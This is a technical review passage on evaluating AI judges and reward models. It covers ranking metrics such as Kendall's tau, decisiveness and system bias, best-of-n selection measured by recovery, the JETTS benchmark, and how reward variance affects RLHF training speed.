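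Here $w^H$ is the human win rate, $w^J$ is the judge's, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 1 leaves every win rate unchanged, an $\alpha$ of 2 turns 80% into 90%, and an $\alpha$ of 5 turns 80% into 98%. Values below 1 pull win rates towards 50%. A win rate of 50% stays the same for any $\alpha$, so decisiveness alone never changes which system wins.

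The judges' $\alpha$ values ranged from 0.6 to 5.5. A high $\alpha$ is bad for reporting a win rate but good for ranking, because a larger gap between systems is easier to tell apart from noise. Decisiveness had a correlation of 0.55 with tau. The average squared distance between a judge's win rates and people's was almost unrelated to tau (−0.19 with Bradley–Terry rankings), so choosing a judge by the accuracy of its win rates is a poor way to find a good ranker. The exaggeration of gaps may not all come from the judges, since the human votes came from many people with different tastes, whose disagreements pull the human win rates towards 50%.

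System bias is what remains after allowing for decisiveness. For a system $s$, it is the average difference, over all its opponents $t$, between the judge's win rate and the win rate that the human votes and the judge's $\alpha$ would predict:

$$B_s = \operatorname{mean}_t\big[\,w^J_{st} - F(w^H_{st};\,\alpha)\,\big]$$

The standard deviation of $B_s$ across systems measures how much a judge's bias varies between systems. It had a correlation of −0.56 with tau, so judges with more variable bias tended to rank systems worse.

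Most judges shared some biases. They overrated Athene-70B so much that many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Averaging several judges wouldn't remove biases like these. Judges' preference for their own answers was less consistent. Llama 3 70B overrated itself by about 15 percentage points with the two scoring prompts but not at all with the yes/no prompt.

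A judge can have little system bias and still rank systems poorly. Llama 3.1 8B with the yes/no prompt had the smallest bias of all 48 set-ups, but it was also the least decisive, and its tau was only 0.74. Decisiveness and bias help explain why a judge ranks well or badly, but they depend on the same human votes as tau, so a developer can't measure them without human data on the systems.

### Choosing a ranking judge from item-level results

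Developers who need a judge for ranking often look at benchmarks that measure accuracy on single pairs of answers, because those results are the easiest to find. Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench and found that the most accurate judges there weren't always the best at ranking systems. The comparison is imperfect because the language models had slightly different prompts on the two benchmarks. Some reward models may also fit RewardBench too closely, since their developers want them to score well on it.

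Gao and colleagues ran a cleaner test on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records both human preferences and which system wrote each answer. They ordered the judges first by how often each one chose the answer that people preferred, and then by how closely each judge's ranking of the systems matched the ranking based on human preferences. The two orders differed substantially, although the prompts, answers and human preferences were identical.

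The system-level order of judges carried over to new data. It was very similar to the orders from AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, which have different prompts and systems. A ranking test on other systems therefore seems to predict a judge's ranking ability better than an item-level test on the systems one cares about. If only item-level data are available, answers from real systems are preferable. Of two item-level test sets in the study, the one with artificially constructed answers was a worse guide to ranking ability.

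Even when a judge is tested on ranking, its results on one set of prompts may not hold for another. Qwen 2.5 72B's rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.49 on AlpacaEval and 0.84 on Arena Hard.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim tested the claim that weak agreement on single answers still gives sound rankings. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the prompt and the analysis before collecting the main results. They predicted that the median judge would have a kappa below 0.6 but a tau above 0.8.

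In each of the 4,000 comparisons between the nine systems, one user voted for the better answer, and each judge saw the two answers in both orders. If a judge chose the same system both times, that system won; otherwise, the comparison was a tie. Han and Kim fitted Bradley–Terry models to the votes and to each judge's results, counting a tie as half a win for each system.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
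|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the prediction failed. When item-level agreement was weak, the ranking could be nearly perfect or little better than chance. An evaluator who reports low agreement and says that errors average out over many answers hasn't shown which kind of ranking the judge produces.

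Kappa would still have helped to choose a judge here, because the judges with higher kappas also had higher taus, apart from ties. But five judges are too few to establish a pattern, and the larger studies found exceptions to it.

Flash-Lite ranks systems well, but its kappa is only 0.30, partly because it is measured against single votes, which are noisy. 25 judgments from Haiku or Flash-Lite were nearly always enough to identify a clear winner, while human votes took 50 or more in eight of the 23 pairs. These judges' choices were therefore less noisy than the votes. The sample also excluded votes for a tie, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement.

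Luna's problem was probably its bias towards Anthropic's systems. The voters ranked Anthropic's three systems last, but Luna gave them a win rate 24.5 percentage points higher than the voters did. Moving those three above the other six would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs, so this bias alone could account for most of Luna's 15 errors. Opus and Sonnet made a milder version of the same mistake, ranking Claude Opus 4 fourth when the voters ranked it seventh.

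Tau alone couldn't have revealed that the judges' errors are systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges that had the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but disagreed with the voters at random. All five real taus were within the range of the simulated ones. With only nine systems, the systematic errors are visible only in a breakdown by company.

#### Does a second judge help?

Evaluators without human labels sometimes repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairs with a clear human winner, with Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna as judges. On average, 80% of a single judge's statistically significant conclusions were right, compared with 90% of those that two judges shared.

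All of this improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the other one, so checking one against the other didn't help. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna left eight conclusions, seven of them right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell whether two judges are like Haiku and Flash-Lite or like Haiku and Luna.

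The three judges' disagreements with voters also overlapped. When none of them called a tie, all three disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share biases, but all three would also disagree with an unusual vote, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Voter noise probably matters a lot, because the overlap was smaller for pairs of systems that differed more in quality. The three judges also reached the same wrong conclusion about only one pair of systems as a whole.

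#### How far the results reach

Tau is a coarse measure with only nine systems, and the human ranking is also an estimate. The votes covered 33 pairs of systems, and ten of these had no clear winner, so some of the "wrong" orders in the table may involve systems that people like about equally. The votes also measure which answers users prefer, and these may not be the correct ones. Opus and Sonnet agreed with voters less than the smaller Haiku did, perhaps because they give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this.

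Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning. Luna's poor result may therefore be due to this setting rather than the model.

Han and Kim had also registered a sixth judge but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. Including it couldn't have made the prediction correct, because even with a perfect sixth judge the median tau would have been 0.78 (halfway between 0.67 and 0.89), still below 0.8.

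### When judges agree with each other

Judges also agree with one another more closely when ranking whole systems than when scoring single answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.99, while their scores for single answers by the same model had an average Pearson correlation of 0.72. A stricter measure of agreement, which also falls when some judges give higher scores overall than others, was 0.67.

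These figures are compatible because the 0.99 includes differences between models, while the 0.72 compares only answers by the same model. The 32 models differed widely. Some had not been trained to follow instructions, and average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10.

Averaging also removes most of the random disagreement. Suppose the scores for one model's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and two judges correlate at 0.72 because each adds its own random error to a shared score. That error has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Averaged over 100 answers, it shrinks to about 0.1 points, far too small to reorder models that are several points apart.

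Song and colleagues had no human ratings, so the 0.99 doesn't show that the judges' ranking is right. Errors that judges share also increase their agreement. In one case, Gemini and Claude scored a pitch for a tutoring company in China 9.9 and 9.3, praising its formatting and growth figures, even though China had banned that kind of business in 2021.

The judges also agreed less about better models' answers. Their average correlation was 0.81 for models without instruction training and 0.76 for models trained to reason. Song and colleagues conclude that judges fall back on surface features when answers are good. A simpler explanation is that when a model's answers are all similar in quality, judges have few differences to agree on. The worst model in the study fits this explanation better. Its average score was 1.2, so nearly all its answers must have been terrible, and the judges' correlation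 on them was only 0.60, about the same as for the best model.

### Why close systems are harder to rank

Most developers want to compare two versions of the same model, or the few best models available. A high correlation across many systems is weak evidence that a judge can do this well, because it can come largely from comparisons that developers don't need a judge for, such as a frontier model against a small model from three years ago.

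Suppose people score five systems 20, 50, 51, 52 and 53, and a judge scores the same systems 20, 53, 52, 51 and 50. The judge ranks the top four in reverse order, yet its Pearson correlation with the human scores is 0.99. Kendall's tau is less affected by a single bad system, and here it is −0.2. But if the evaluator adds five more weak systems with widely spaced scores, and the judge orders them correctly, tau rises to 0.73 even though the top four are still reversed.

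#### Evidence from machine translation

This happened with real systems in a yearly machine translation competition. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalyzed the organizers' 2019 comparison of automatic metrics with human ratings. These metrics are older than today's AI judges, but the statistics are the same. Mathur and colleagues removed systems whose human scores were far from the median and recalculated the correlations.

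| Metric and language pair | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-2, English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM, English–German | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU, English–Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU, Gujarati–English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2's scores for 20 of the 22 English–German systems were unrelated to their quality, but it looked like a good metric because it gave low scores to the other two, which were bad. The outliers also made BLEU look about as good as ESIM, a better metric. In the last row, the correlation rises when outliers are removed because the metric had overrated a bad system. Removing outliers leaves out that error, so an evaluator should report the correlation both with and without them.

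The correlation for only the best systems is unreliable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was −1 for the top four systems and 1 for those ranked second to fifth, although the two groups share three systems. With so few systems of such similar quality, the correlation is mostly noise, and some of the differences in human scores may be too. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems in pairs and counting two kinds of mistake: accepting an improvement that people don't see, and missing one that they do.

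#### Evidence from chatbots

Gao and colleagues measured the problem for AI judges with a version of Kendall's tau that counts only pairs of systems whose human ratings differ by less than a chosen amount. It also leaves out pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlap, so that the judge isn't penalized when human ratings don't clearly favor one system.

For almost all judges, the restricted tau fell sharply as the systems' ratings got closer. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, it dropped by about 0.25 when the ratings differed by about 40 points or less, which means the judge put roughly 12 or 13 more of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a system 40 points ahead wins about 56% of the time.

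#### Evidence from search

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether AI judges can detect small differences between search systems. They took existing search results with human relevance labels and made an artificial system that put the documents in the best possible order. They then made five worse versions by swapping some of the best documents with some of the worst. According to the human labels, any two of the six systems differed by a statistically significant amount.

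Three Gemini models acted as judges and labeled how relevant each document was, while a fourth, very small one was useless. The judges' scores put three of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order on one set of queries (tau = 0.60) and one pair in the wrong order on another (tau = 0.87). The best judge also had trouble with real search systems. It found no significant difference between two systems that people could clearly tell apart, and it found a significant difference between two systems that people couldn't tell apart.

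Tau fell to 0.14 or less for all three judges when Balog and colleagues added seven search systems that use language models and a simple keyword search, although adding systems can also raise tau. The strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored all seven language-model systems above the best possible order. On the first set of queries, that order scored 0.89 and the best language-model system scored 0.75 by the human labels, while Gemini gave them 0.86 and 0.95.

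The size of this reversal may be partly an artifact. The artificial systems used the same human labels that were used to evaluate them, so any mistakes in those labels raised their scores. A judge that disagreed with a mistaken label would rightly lower those scores. But a judge can also favor search systems that work much as it does, since both estimate how relevant a document is to a query.

A tau of 0.87 measured on one group of systems may not hold for another. The test should include systems of the same kinds as the ones a developer wants to compare, and as close to each other in quality. If one of those systems uses the same model as the judge, or a closely related one, the test should include a system like that too.

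## Judges that pick the best of several answers

When a judge ranks AI systems, its random errors average out over many prompts. They don't average out in best-of-n selection, where the judge picks which of n answers the user sees, because a good choice on one prompt doesn't help a user who asked something else.

Only how the judge ranks answers to the same prompt matters. If a judge scores all four answers to a hard question 30 points too low, it still picks the same one. Rescaling a judge's scores therefore can't improve its choices, as long as higher scores stay higher. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better. The overall correlation between the two sets of scores rose by 23% on average, but the answers the judges selected were no better.

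### Top-1 accuracy and recovery

Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the best answer. If several answers share the highest score, the system chooses among them at random.

Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's average} - \text{random average}}{\text{perfect average} - \text{random average}}$$

Each average is the mean quality of the selected answers over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect choice.

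In an example from Landesberg, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice gets 0.74 on average, and perfect choice gets 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score is choosing at random, so its top-1 accuracy is 25% and its recovery is 0%. If it ties only the best two for first place, it gets 0.80 on average, for a top-1 accuracy of 50% and a recovery of 37%. A judge that always picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27%, because that answer is worse than the average of the four.

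A judge that always picks the second-best answer has a top-1 accuracy of 0%, but its recovery can still be high. If the answers are worth 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.49, its recovery is 95%. Recovery is usually the more useful metric when a near-best answer is almost as good as the best. If exactly one answer is correct and the rest are equally wrong, the two metrics give the same information.

Recovery doesn't measure how large the possible gain is. When a model's answers are all about equally good, even a perfect judge improves quality very little, so a developer should also report the gain in quality.

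### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different standing instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored every answer separately from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
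| Overall correlation with the reference scores | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with the same judge score | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy (random choice: 25%) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The judge did only slightly better than random choice. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that the selected answers averaged about 78 points out of 100, compared with 76 for random choice and 85 for perfect choice.

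With between-prompt shares of 74% and 81% of the variance, differences between prompts account for about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47. Differences between answers to the same prompt account for only 0.06. The overall correlation would have been about 0.41 if the judge had been useless at selection and about 0.63 if it had been perfect.

Ties also hurt the judge. It used only about 20 different scores, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. A finer scale alone probably wouldn't help much. In Landesberg's simulations, recovery was 58% with continuous scores and 55% with a 20-level scale. The real judge's problem was that it gave most answers to the same prompt the same score. Breaking a tie helps only if the judge can tell which answer is better. On a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place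 from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

#### Other judges

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

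The overall correlation ranks these judges in the same order as recovery does, so a developer who used it to choose among them would have picked the best one. It is much less useful for predicting how much a judge will help. For example, a judge with a correlation of 0.59 captures less than half of the possible gain.

The within-prompt correlation, on the other hand, is close to recovery for all five judges. There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that the quality $O$ of the answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the judge's score is

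$$S = \rho\,O + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Z$$

where $Z$ is random noise with the same distribution and $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation. An answer with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$. Since $S$ and $O$ have the same distribution, the highest of n scores is on average as far above the mean as the best of n answers is. The selected answer therefore gets a share $\rho$ of the possible gain, whatever the value of n.

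Real scores have ties and don't follow a normal distribution, so the rule can fail. GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with GPT-5.2's scores but a recovery of 2%. The rule still gives a useful first guess when a developer knows only the correlation.

#### Weaknesses of the study

The paper's main test doesn't quite match how developers usually select answers. Most generate several answers with one model and one set of instructions, and such answers may be harder to tell apart. Landesberg tested this case with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's scores, but its recovery was 2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be quite different.

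Landesberg also doesn't explain who or what produced the reference scores in the main test, which came from existing data. The prompts and answers match those that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. In that study, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. If the data are the same, the reference scores are GPT-5's ratings, and GPT-5.2 may have done well partly because it is closely related to GPT-5.

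The main test would then also have compared GPT-5 with itself, which makes a recovery of 21% surprisingly low. In another of Landesberg's tests, on 40 prompts, GPT-5 had a recovery of 80%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The judge's scores in the main test may actually have come from GPT-4.1-nano. The paper gives GPT-5's temperature, a setting for randomness, as 0, but Landesberg and Narayan report that this setting wasn't available for the same version of GPT-5. They did run GPT-4.1-nano at 0. This doesn't prove a mix-up. Whichever model it was, the judge had an overall correlation of 0.47 and captured 21% of the possible gain.

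### JETTS: ten judges and answers from one model

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested judges on answers that all came from the same model. Their benchmark, JETTS, has eight datasets of math problems, coding tasks and instructions to follow. Eight models with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters generated the answers. The ten judges had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them specifically for judging. JETTS measures how much better a model's final answers are when a judge helps, in three tasks:

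1. In re-ranking, the judge picks one of ten complete answers. One of the ten is the model's default answer, which it produces by always taking the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).
2. In step-by-step search, the model writes ten versions of the first line of an answer. The judge keeps the best five, the model continues each of them in two ways, and the process repeats until the answers are finished.
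3. In revision, the judge writes a critique of the default answer and the model rewrites the answer, up to nine times. The judge then picks one of the versions.

For re-ranking and search, Zhou and colleagues use a score much like recovery, except that zero is the quality of the default answer instead of a randomly chosen one. For revision, they divide the quality of the final answers by that of the default or re-ranked answers, whichever are better, so a score below 1 means revision wasn't worth doing.

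| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best ordinary reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Reward model for single steps | – | 0.195 | – |
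| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Random choice has a negative score because the default answer is usually better than a random one. A judge can therefore do better than random choice and still do worse than the default answer, as Themis did. With random choice as the baseline, Skywork-Critic 70B's re-ranking score corresponds to a recovery of roughly 31%, and the best reward model's to roughly 26%.

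Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges can compete with reward models at re-ranking, but only the largest judges did. Two of the three judges with 70 billion parameters did better than the best reward model. All seven smaller judges did worse, even though the reward models had only 8 or 27 billion parameters.

In step-by-step search, every judge did worse than a 7-billion-parameter reward model that was trained to score single steps of math solutions, while the judges were trained to grade complete answers. The judges' critiques didn't help either. They often praised wrong answers for being easy to follow or criticized the style of correct ones, and the model rewriting the answers sometimes made a correct one wrong.

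The judges helped most with following instructions, helped less with math, and were mostly harmful for code. In math, judges much smaller than the model they were helping did harm on average. The judges' success with instructions may be partly because JETTS uses GPT-4 Turbo to determine which answers are good on one of the two instruction datasets, and the judges may share GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.

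Even a helpful judge may not be worth using if a simpler method works as well. On two of the math datasets, Zhou and colleagues also took the most common final answer among the ten. No judge reliably beat this majority vote, and the few that ever beat it did so mostly when the model generating the answers was weak. Reward models also have the advantage of needing little compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that verifiers that only output a score are more practical on a realistic compute budget than those that generate text before they decide.

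These judges are small by current standards, so newer ones may score higher, but the comparison with RewardBench should stay useful for longer than the scores. The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic are only four points apart on RewardBench. A developer who saw only that result would probably choose the 8B version, but the 70B version helps far more with re-ranking. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. That works less well when one model wrote all the answers.

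### Scoring answers separately or comparing them

Comparing every pair of answers takes 6 judgments for 4 answers, 45 for 10 and 8,128 for 128, so it is worth the extra computation only if it works considerably better than scoring each answer separately.

Landesberg tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs of answers:

| Method | Tied pairs | Agreement on untied pairs | Tie-aware agreement | Recovery |
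|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs whose answers had tied when scored separately. In 3,662 of these pairs, one answer had a higher reference score, and direct comparison picked it 78.5% of the time. The recovery figures are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which makes both figures higher than they would be in normal use.

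In Landesberg's test, judges did worse when they compared all six pairs of four answers than when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12% with comparisons and 26% with separate scores, on 100 prompts. GPT-5's was 69% with comparisons and 80% with separate scores, on 40 prompts. The comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and for both judges, a random four of the six comparisons gave a higher recovery than all six, which is hard to explain except by chance.

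The doubt about the main test's scores also affects this result. If the separate scores for the 7,000 pairs came from GPT-4.1-nano, the first test compared a weak judge's scores with a strong judge's choices. The strong judge may even have supplied the reference scores. The jump from 21% to 61% would then be weak evidence about the two methods. In the 40-prompt test, GPT-5 clearly produced both sets of judgments, and comparisons had no advantage.

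Other studies give better evidence for comparing answers. On nearly every dataset in JETTS, judges did better when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored each one separately from 1 to 5. The separate scores were too lenient, and some judges gave all ten answers the same high score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models pick the best of their own solutions to coding and math problems. Comparing solutions improved accuracy by up to 10% over scoring them separately on the same ten-point scale.

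Singh and colleagues run a tournament instead of comparing every pair of answers. The judge first compares each answer with a few others. Later rounds match answers that have done about equally well, because those comparisons give the most information about which answer is best. The judge rates both answers in a pair, and a wide win counts for more than a narrow one. For 16 answers, 32 comparisons can replace the full 120.

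A judge can declare fewer ties without finding more real differences between answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same comparisons several times with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Many of the judges' choices flipped between repetitions, including on questions where their separate scores for the two answers were almost identical. This does no harm if the answers are equally good, but a developer who counts untied choices as a sign of a good judge would be misled.

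Another way to deal with uncertain choices is to pass some prompts to a better and more expensive judge. Landesberg simulated this by using the reference scores for a quarter of 500 prompts. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gap between the top two scores was barely better than choosing at random, because the gap was almost always zero. It worked better to ask the judge for a range around each score and pass on the prompts with the widest ranges. This achieved 26% of the improvement over random choice that was possible with perfect knowledge of where the judge's mistakes did the most harm.

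### Why more answers and more judging reach a limit

Generating more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it also gives the judge more wrong answers to choose from. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two small models generate 128 answers to each problem in math, coding and puzzles, and then judge their own answers. As the number of answers grew, the models' choices fell further behind a perfect judge's.

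Judging the answers repeatedly and averaging the scores helps only up to a point. Let $p$ be the probability that a wrong answer scores at least as high as a right one. Buvanesh and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part, the squared bias, is large when the judge consistently gets the order of the two answers wrong. The second part, the variance, is large when the order changes from one round of judging to the next. Averaging over many rounds will usually put the right answer ahead if a single round gets the order wrong 30% of the time, but it will usually put the wrong answer ahead if a single round gets the order wrong 70% of the time.

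In the experiments, variance kept falling as the models did more judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough judging, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ordering errors.

They also propose a method that takes less compute than comparing pairs, in which the judge scores random groups of four answers together and averages each answer's scores over several rounds. On math and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the best of the other methods, which included V1's tournament. On code, the methods were about equally accurate. Groups of eight increased the bias on code, perhaps because comparing so many programs at once is hard. Even with groups of four, accuracy was on average 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 answers was correct.

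### Choosing a test for this use

Scores on a benchmark where a judge picks the best of four answers can predict the judge's performance in best-of-n selection well, because the two tasks are nearly the same. A judge gets no credit for recognizing that a prompt is hard, and it loses credit when it ties the best answer with others. Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of this kind, correlate at 0.87 with their results in best-of-n selection.

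An overall correlation can't reliably measure how well a judge picks the best of several answers, because differences between prompts can raise it. Landesberg shows that for any overall correlation between 0 and 1, one can construct a judge with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

A good benchmark can show which judge is better but may not show how much that judge will help on a developer's own prompts. In Landesberg's tests with four answers per prompt, recovery was 87% on RewardBench 2 and 32% on a set of math problems. Like agreement, recovery depends on the candidate answers. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, recovery rose from 21% to 67% and the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82.

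A developer should therefore measure recovery on answers from the model that will generate them in the product, with as many answers per prompt as the product will use. The developer also needs a human rating or a correctness check for every answer to a prompt, to know which one was best. The number of prompts can be fairly modest. Landesberg used the reference scores for only about 500 of the 5,000 prompts and estimated recovery at 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%.

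## Judges that supply the reward in training

When an AI judge supplies the reward in training, its scores change the model, whereas in best-of-n selection the judge only picks among answers the model already gives. A judge used in training therefore soon has to score answers unlike the ones the developer tested it on. Training also makes the answers that the judge overrates more common, so an error that was rare at the start of a run can affect most answers by the end.

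### The training loop

The model that learns from the scores is the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy generates one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The judge scores every answer.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more likely and answers with low scores become less likely.
4. The adjusted policy answers the next batch of prompts.

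In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy objective. The algorithm maximizes the reward model's score, and the developer hopes that the quality of the answers rises with it.

Many developers also penalize the policy for moving too far from where it started. The algorithm then maximizes

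$$E[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the policy before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two differ in the answers they tend to give, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them closer together.

As in best-of-n selection, only differences between the judge's scores for answers to the same prompt matter. Training also depends on two things that a fixed test set doesn't measure: how far apart the judge scores the policy's own answers, and how well it scores the answers the policy learns to give later in the run.

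### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

The effect of score differences is easiest to see with a policy that can give only two answers to a prompt. It gives the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, and the judge scores them $r_1$ and $r_2$. The expected score is $J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$. A language model doesn't adjust $p$ directly but the log-odds $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. So

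$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

This gradient determines how much the policy changes in each round. Here it is for two judges that both prefer the better answer:

| | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer | Gradient at p = 50% | Gradient at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.0050 |
| Judge Y | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.0125 | 0.0005 |

Both judges are 100% accurate and would be equally good in best-of-n selection. In training, Judge Y needs ten times as many rounds for the same improvement. The last column shows that learning is also slow with either judge when the policy rarely gives the better answer.

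With a KL penalty, the size of the difference also determines where training ends. The log-odds of the better answer stop rising once they have increased by $(r_1 - r_2)/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the policy starts at 50%, training with Judge X produces a policy that gives the better answer almost every time, while training with Judge Y produces one that gives it 73% of the time, even with more training.

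For more than two answers, the corresponding quantity is reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. With two answers, it equals $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2$.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance makes training slow, no matter how accurate the reward model is. If $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. A reward model with a thousandth of the variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, the minimum is proportional to $V^{-1/2}$, so the same drop in variance raises it about 32-fold.

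Razin and colleagues also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score and ranks all the other answers in the wrong order, with scores close together. If there are 100 possible answers, it correctly orders only the 99 pairs that include the excellent answer, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is 2%. But the policy quickly learns to give the excellent answer. A perfectly accurate reward model that scores all of the policy's likely answers almost the same can take arbitrarily long to produce the same improvement.

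At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is bad. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a high score for an answer that the policy almost never gives has no effect. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor one for another.

#### The experiment

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. In place of human preferences, they used scores from a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had labeled. The five differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which the pairs were the policy's own answers. The remaining pairs came from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences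 between the true rewards without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale, so a low variance couldn't just reflect smaller units.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
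| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

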